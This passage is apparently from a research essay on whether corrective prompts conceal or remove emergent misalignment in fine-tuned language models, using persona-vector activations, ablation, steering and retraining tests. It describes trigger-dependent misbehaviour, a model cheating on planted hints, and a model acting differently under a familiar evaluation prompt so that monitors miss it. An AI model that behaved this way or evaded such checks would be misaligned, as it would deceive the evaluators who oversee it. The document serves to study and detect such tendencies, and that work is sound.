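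Models that behave almost equally well can respond very differently to retraining. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers were misaligned. They then tried several ways of repairing it, including ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and rewards those that score above the group's average. Their own method, PEARL, also trains the model to recover from mistakes by starting some answers partway through a bad response and rewarding the model for finishing well.

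They then trained the repaired models on insecure code again:

| Repair method | Misaligned after repair | After 18,000 more insecure examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 3.83% | 14.82% |
| GRPO | 3.15% | 6.28% |
| PEARL | 1.02% | Below 2% |

The first two models differed by less than one percentage point after repair, but by more than eight after retraining. The behavioural test had not shown how much more fragile the first repair was. If a persisting activation marks a hidden tendency, it should predict this kind of difference. A good test would be to measure persona activity in the repaired models before retraining them. However, these repairs changed the weights, so a prediction that worked here might not work when a prompt corrects the model's behaviour.

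The kind of retraining matters too. When He and colleagues trained the repaired models on 6,000 harmless reasoning examples, broad misalignment hardly changed. They had also taught a model to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a planted hint. Fine-tuning reduced its cheating to 5.9%, but the harmless training raised it to 11.1%. A behaviour with a specific trigger can evidently return without further bad examples, although the increase was much smaller in Qwen3-4B.

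Fast relearning does not show that a tendency was active beforehand. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, predict that a model will relearn good behaviour faster than it first learned it, even if later training has made that behaviour rare. In a simplified version of their theory, the pull of the training data on the next token is

pull = (π⁺ − π⁻) · p

Here π⁺ is the model's distribution over next tokens in aligned answers, π⁻ is its distribution in answers that are not aligned, and p is the distribution in the training data. Neither π⁺ nor π⁻ depends directly on how common aligned answers are. A model can rarely give aligned answers and still be pulled strongly towards giving more of them, if those few answers closely resemble the training data. Huang and colleagues report accelerated relearning in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and sentiment.

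The same reasoning should work in reverse for bad advice. The medical model could relearn it quickly because its rare bad answers already look like the training examples, regardless of its persona activity under the corrective prompt. Fast relearning alone is therefore a sign of earlier exposure, which the researcher already knew about. A more informative test would compare models with the same earlier training but different persisting activation, for instance under two different corrective prompts.

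Differences in the retraining data can also create a false result. In the experiments behind *An Emergent Mirage*, a model repaired with a few good examples seemed to resist becoming misaligned again. The resistance disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths of the good and bad answers. Without that check, they might have reported that the repair had removed the tendency.

### Tendencies that a low reading misses

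All of these tests start from a persisting activation. A low reading doesn't rule out a hidden tendency, because a disposition that depends on a trigger can be inactive inside the model until the trigger appears. Measuring the persona-switch models only on ordinary questions would have missed their tendency, since their projections onto the evil vector rose only with the trigger phrase.

Both tests cover only the inputs the researcher has tried, and measuring activations more precisely won't change that. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a particular cue, and no test question contains that cue, the cue can't affect the model's answers or its activations. The model then passes both tests for the same reason, so passing the activation test adds little evidence to passing the behavioural test.

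A low reading may also mean that the researcher measured the wrong direction. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that misalignment eventually came back when they kept training on bad data, even though they were still constraining the features that had controlled it. The misbehaviour presumably no longer depended on those features, so anyone who monitored only them could have missed its return.

Failing to find a direction for a trait is even weaker evidence that a model lacks the trait. The usual extraction failed to find an evil vector in gpt-oss-20b, but a vector that Zeng and colleagues took from a fine-tuned variant worked there.

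A low reading can change an evaluator's conclusion only a little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of models have a hidden tendency, and that the reading is high in 60% of those and in 10% of the rest. Out of 100 models, 12 with a hidden tendency and 8 without one have high readings, so a high reading means a 60% chance of a hidden tendency. Among the 80 models with low readings, 8 still have one, so a low reading reduces the risk from 20% to 10%. That is useful but not nearly enough to clear a model. The reduction is smaller if triggered dispositions are more common than these numbers assume.

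The projection can still help find the missing triggers. The researcher can run thousands of varied questions and contexts through the medical model under its corrective prompt and measure the projection only at the last token before the response, which takes one pass per input and no sampling. The researcher can then sample many answers to the inputs where the projection most exceeds the reference model's. The correlations Kwon and colleagues found give some reason to expect more failures among these inputs than in a random selection. The researcher should also sample answers to randomly selected inputs, because any misbehaviour there shows what the projection misses.

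## Deciding between a mask, a selected character and a by-product

These tests on the medical model will produce many results, and some may support different readings. It helps to write down what each reading predicts before running the tests, because afterwards a researcher can make almost any set of results fit a favourite explanation.

### The case for each reading

The best evidence for the mask reading comes from the reward-hacking model that Wang and colleagues studied. Its toxic persona latent was active, and the model also misbehaved in ways that the standard test had missed.

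The best evidence for the selection reading is how completely context can change a model's character. In the persona-switch models, activation along the evil vector stayed near baseline until the trigger appeared. When Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma an evil character, its preference for harmless tasks reversed. If a prompt can displace a good character this thoroughly, it may also be possible to displace a bad one with a prompt.

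The correct-advice model from the six-model experiment supports the by-product reading. It behaved well, yet it lay 61% of the way to the misaligned model along a direction that had passed an ablation test.

In the table, the excess is the medical model's projection under the corrective prompt minus a reference model's, and the margin gap is the same difference for the log-probability margin.

| Measurement or test | Mask | Selection | By-product |
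|---|---|---|---|
| Excess over the original model | Clear | Small, or clear without affecting answers | Clear if medical training causes it, near zero if the prompt's words do |
| Excess over the benign fine-tune | Clear | Small, or clear without affecting answers | Near zero |
| Excess and margin gap, question by question | Correlated | Uncorrelated | Uncorrelated once subject matter is controlled for |
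| Ablating the direction under the prompt | Margin gap shrinks | Margin gap unchanged | Margin gap unchanged |
| Weakening the prompt or adding a medical cue | Misbehaviour returns sooner where the excess is larger | Misbehaviour may return, but the earlier excess does not predict when | Same as selection |
| Steering under the prompt | Lower dose than the references need | Similar dose | Similar dose to the benign fine-tune |
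| Brief retraining under the prompt | Faster relapse where the excess is larger | Speed unrelated to the excess | Speed unrelated to the excess |
| Rewording the prompt | Excess remains when the prompt names only good conduct | Excess depends on the character described | All models rise and fall with the words for harm |

Misbehaviour that returns is compatible with all three readings, because the weights can still produce it. Only under the mask reading should the excess activation affect the model's answers and predict failure. The selected-character and by-product readings are harder to tell apart, mainly by comparing the model with the benign fine-tune and checking the effect of rewording.

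### The persona selection model

The selection reading rests on a broader theory of how language models produce characters. According to Marks and colleagues, a model learns in pretraining to predict text partly by modelling the people in it. In one of their examples, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and a pretrained model needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants to continue the story well. The Assistant is likewise a character in a chat transcript, and post-training refines the model's representation of it.

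On this account, a prompt is evidence about who is speaking. Before post-training was common, developers could get a basic assistant by putting fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. The pretrained model then gave a helpful reply because that had become the most probable continuation.

We can understand fine-tuning in much the same way. A training example raises the probability of characters who would have given that answer. Someone who gives dangerously wrong medical advice is more likely than most people to be malicious or sarcastic, so training on such advice shifts the Assistant towards those traits. The account also explains inoculation prompting, because giving bad advice on request is only weak evidence about a speaker's character.

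Marks and colleagues describe this conditioning in words. With only two possible characters, and treating the training data D and the system prompt s as independent evidence, it becomes

odds(malicious : careful) = prior odds × [p(D | malicious) / p(D | careful)] × [p(s | malicious) / p(s | careful)]

Suppose the prior odds of the malicious character against the careful one are 1 to 1,000, and the bad medical data multiply them by 10,000. The malicious character is then ten times as probable as the careful one. A corrective prompt that divides the odds by 1,000 makes the careful character 100 times as probable as the malicious one. If a medical cue then multiplies the odds by 50, they rise to 1 to 2, and the malicious character would supply about a third of the answers. On this account, we would therefore expect conditional misalignment.

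The strict version, in which fine-tuning only updates such probabilities, is probably wrong. Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong, partly because post-trained models contain some features that their pretrained versions lack.

### Whether anything lies behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour. One extreme view is the "masked shoggoth", named after an internet image of a tentacled creature wearing a friendly mask. In this view, the model has its own, possibly alien, goals and plays the Assistant only to serve them. The opposite extreme is that the model has no goals and works like an operating system running a simulation, so any goals in its output belong to the simulated character.

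Their observations do not settle the matter. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as metadata from a programming notebook. That counts against a strong shoggoth view, since we might expect a model with its own aims to show them outside chats. But in a coin-flip test like Nguyen's, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's text with the result that led to its preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Either a shoggoth with preferences or an operating system in which the Assistant's traits carry over into other text could explain this.

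The mask reading requires only that a misaligned tendency still affects the answer, not that the tendency belongs to a shoggoth, an alien agent behind the Assistant. On one intermediate view, a human-like character plays the Assistant as an actor would, so a malicious character could play a careful adviser. High activity along a persona direction would fit the malicious actor better than the shoggoth, because researchers extract these directions from examples of recognisably human villainy, and an alien goal might not activate them at all.

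Even if the system prompt selects a well-behaved character, the model may not be safe. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer as Bob when asked about the Olympics and as Alice on most other subjects. Neither character lies, but the model still withholds information it has. The medical model might likewise switch to a sincere, careful character whenever it recognises the corrective prompt, and an evaluator who always used that prompt would get a false impression of how the model behaves without it.

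The persona selection model allows two explanations of a persisting activation. The activation could reflect the probability the language model still assigns to the malicious character, in which case a more convincing corrective prompt should lower both the activation and the margin. It could also represent a character who isn't speaking, just as a language model represents David while writing Linda's lines. The theory doesn't determine which of these a projection measures or how large either should be.

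### Why a tendency can be in the weights and still depend on context

The mask and selection readings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the weights from the current activations. *Where is the Mind?* argues that persona vectors act as gateways to ways of answering that the weights already contain. Fine-tuning on a narrow coding task could hardly add information about whom a villain would invite to dinner. More plausibly, the model already contained that information and fine-tuning made it accessible. The weights contain the malicious way of answering, and the context helps determine whether the model uses it.

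A simple case shows how this could look in the measurements. As *Where is the Mind?* points out, a LoRA adapter can learn to add the same vector to the residual stream on every input. If v is the persona direction at length one, then at the layer where the adapter acts

h(s, x; θ′) = h(s, x; θ) + αv

The medical model's projection is then α higher than the original model's under every prompt. Suppose α = 8 and the corrective prompt lowers the original model's projection from 2 to −3. The medical model's projection falls from 10 to 5. If misbehaviour starts at about 7, the medical model now behaves well, although its persisting share is (5 + 3) / (10 − 2) = 100%.

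Here the fine-tuned change is fully active and the context still determines the behaviour, so a persisting share of 100% is not evidence for or against concealment. Real fine-tunes can be more complicated. For example, the persona-switch models learned a change that depended on the trigger.

*Where is the Mind?* also distinguishes shallow roles from deeper personas. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort refuses harmful requests, while a model that has taken on the character more deeply does not. Under its system prompt, the medical model could have a careful persona, or a malicious persona playing a careful role. Its answers to ordinary questions might be the same in both cases.

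### Good behaviour as a balance

A fourth possibility is that the corrective prompt strengthens protective assistant features, such as the assistant persona latent, and leaves the misaligned-persona features as active as before. Good behaviour would then depend on the relative strength of the two sets of features. No published study appears to have tested this for a corrective prompt.

OpenAI's steering results give some support to the idea of a balance between protective latents and misaligned activity. Such a balance would explain why weakening many of the protective latents did little harm in the original model, which has little misaligned activity for them to suppress.

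Let m be the activity of the misaligned features and a that of the assistant features, each scaled by its effect on the answer. Suppose the model misbehaves when m − a is above zero:

| Model and prompt | m | a | m − a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no prompt | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| Medical, no prompt | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Medical, corrective prompt | 10 | 12 | −2 |

In this invented example, a researcher who measured only m would conclude that the prompt had changed nothing inside the model, and one who measured only a would conclude that the Assistant had fully returned. Lowering a by 4 would make the prompted medical model misbehave but not the original model.

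A researcher can test the balance hypothesis by measuring the misaligned and assistant features on the same tokens and then intervening on both. With the corrective prompt in place, the researcher holds the assistant features at their unprompted level of 3. A cap like the one Lu and colleagues used on the assistant axis would do this, but with a ceiling instead of a floor. The hypothesis predicts that misbehaviour will return, because m − a is 7 again, and that it will disappear if the researcher also ablates the misaligned features.

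Selection could also predict a return, because lowering the assistant features might bring the other character back. But under selection m would start low and rise after the intervention, whereas under the balance hypothesis it would be high all along. The researcher should therefore record m in the layers after the intervention, both with and without it. If the results support a balance, they also support the mask reading, since the misaligned features would still be influencing the answer, but they would not require an agent that hides anything.

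### Whether there is one misaligned character

These accounts are all simpler if fine-tuning produces one coherent misaligned character, but several findings suggest that it often doesn't. Weckauff and colleagues found that a model trained on bad security advice gave a harmful answer to 97% of questions in at least one of ten attempts, and a model trained on bad legal advice did so for 92%. Yet both models, like the insecure-code model, always picked the description of an aligned AI as their own.

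The mismatch also appeared when the models judged their own answers. The researchers showed each model one of its answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The medical model recognised its most harmful answers 88% of the time, but the insecure-code model did so only 14% of the time. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model. A corrective prompt could therefore change how a model describes itself with little effect on its tendency to give bad advice. For this measurement, a direction taken from harmful answers is safer than one taken from self-descriptions.

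Fine-tuning might also damage a model's ability to keep characters apart. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models play 100 characters and rate 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, ten times each. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its ratings before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Across four model families, a measure of how consistently a character repeated its answers fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code, so much of the inconsistency came from fine-tuning in general.

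They also recorded activations in Qwen3-235B for 1,000 character prompts and calculated

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. PR is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and k if it is spread equally over k. At the final layer, the insecure-code model's PR was 10.5% below the original's, a fall about 7 percentage points larger than the secure-code model's. Averaged over all layers, the difference between the two fine-tunes was only about half a point, and each came from a single training run. The evidence for collapse inside the model is suggestive but thin.

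If collapse occurs, a corrective prompt may select a blurred version of the careful character, and some persisting activity could come from characters that the model no longer separates well. Costa and Vicente argue that the toxic persona latent could reflect either a selected dark character or a failure to maintain coherent ones. A researcher can test for collapse by giving the medical model prompts for many harmless characters, such as tour guides and accountants. If collapse has occurred, the latent should be more active under most of these prompts, and the answers should be less consistent.

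Li and colleagues, who linked misbehaviour to a question's distance from the training data, cast doubt more directly on the idea of a general evil persona. In four models fine-tuned on insecure code, the rank correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.75, meaning that questions closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. When the original models were given an evil system prompt, the correlation averaged −0.08, although it was −0.66 for Olmo. Fine-tuned and prompted "evil" models usually misbehave on different questions.

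They also ablated misalignment directions in an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but ablating one from an insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%. Testing the medical model with a direction from another fine-tune could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion.

These findings suggest a more specific version of the by-product reading, in which the excess measures how closely a question resembles the training data. The researcher can test this by adding each question's distance from the training data to the comparison between excess and margin. Even if distance explains the excess, the activation may not be harmless, because distance also predicts misbehaviour.

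### Directions that change meaning with the persona

A direction may also represent something different under the corrective prompt than it did without one. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. They made it more robust by including examples where the user had declared an "opposite day". They then replayed a conversation in which a model began to talk as though it were conscious. The direction still separated answers to general science questions correctly, but it reversed on questions about the model's own experience, placing the false answers on the "true" side.

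In a transcript of two AI systems arguing about whether they were conscious, the reading switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect, so the change seems to depend on the model playing a part, not just on the subject matter. Lampinen and colleagues also found cases in which the same steering had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

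A corrective prompt that gives the medical model a part to play might do the same to a persona direction. Their margin score offers a cheap check. For each question qᵢ, the researcher prepares a malicious reply aᵢ⁺ and a harmless reply aᵢ⁻, runs both through the medical model under the corrective prompt, and computes

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

where φ is the projection onto the persona direction. If the margin is about as large as it is without the prompt, the direction still separates malicious text from harmless text. If it is near zero or negative, neither a high nor a low projection has its usual meaning.

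Gilg and colleagues looked for something that stays the same under every persona. They trained probes on the preferences of one prompted character in Gemma and applied them to another. The probes' errors leaned much more towards the preferences of the character used in training than towards the Assistant's (average partial correlations of 0.67 and 0.29). This counts against one version of the shoggoth view, in which every character is a mask over the Assistant, because the errors should then have leaned towards the Assistant's preferences. However, the characters were prompted in an ordinary model, not one fine-tuned to be misaligned.

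A fine-tuned character may be more separate from the Assistant than a prompted one. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, and probes hardly transferred between it and the ordinary Assistant in either direction (correlations of −0.10 and 0.05). Correlations for transfer between prompted characters in Gemma were typically 0.4 to 0.7. Because these results come from different models, they can't show that fine-tuning caused the difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model carried over weakly to a version fine-tuned to hide malice in its advice (0.25), although the two had slightly opposed preferences. A direction found by prompting a villain may therefore not cover a fine-tuned one.

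### Three sets of results

The following results for the medical model are invented. In all three cases, the model's sampled answers under the corrective prompt are aligned, and the margin check shows that the direction has kept its meaning.

A result like the following favours the mask reading. The persisting share is 45% against the original model and 40% against the benign fine-tune, with both intervals well above zero. Questions with a larger excess also have a larger margin gap (correlation 0.5 over 100 questions). Ablating the direction while the prompt is in place shrinks the average margin gap from 12 to 5, and the model still follows harmless instructions. The excess remains when the prompt names only good conduct. Across 20 corrective prompts of similar length, those with more persisting activity fail sooner when the researcher weakens them.

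The benign fine-tune and the good-conduct prompt make a by-product unlikely. Some activity could persist if the prompt selected a different character, but that would not explain why removing the activity brings the medical model closer to the original, so the mask reading fits best. The researcher could then test for a balance to find out how the prompt suppresses the tendency.

The following result favours the selection reading. The persisting share is still 25% against both references. Without the prompt, ablating the direction cuts misaligned answers from 30% to 10%. With the prompt, ablation leaves the margin gap at 4, and the excess does not predict the gap on individual questions. Steering has to raise the projection to 11 before the prompted model misbehaves, compared with 7 without the prompt. A prompt that describes a blunt but conscientious engineer and does not mention harm lowers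 the activity and corrects the answers equally well. When a medical cue brings the bad advice back, the projection jumps to its unprompted level just before the answer.

The most informative result is that ablating the direction affects the answers when the model is misbehaving but not under the prompt, as expected if another character is then responding. If ablation had changed nothing in either condition, the researcher might have chosen the wrong direction. We therefore conclude that the prompt selects a different character, although a tendency that works through other directions could still be present. The prompt also does not make the model safe to deploy, because the bad advice returns after the cue.

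This result does not settle which of the three explanations is right. The persisting share is 40% against the original model but 10% against the benign fine-tune, with an interval from −10% to 30%. Ablation under the prompt leaves the margin gap unchanged, which looks like a selected character. But about half the time, the ablated model also ignores a harmless instruction to answer in two sentences. Ablation may therefore have lowered the gap by removing a misaligned influence and raised it again by weakening the corrective prompt, and the two effects could cancel.

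All three readings remain possible. Finding that a medical cue brings back bad advice would not distinguish them, since all three allow for it. Testing more questions would narrow the interval for the persisting share but would not separate the two effects of ablation. Separating them requires an intervention that leaves instruction-following intact, such as replacing the projection with the benign fine-tune's average under the same prompt instead of setting it to zero.
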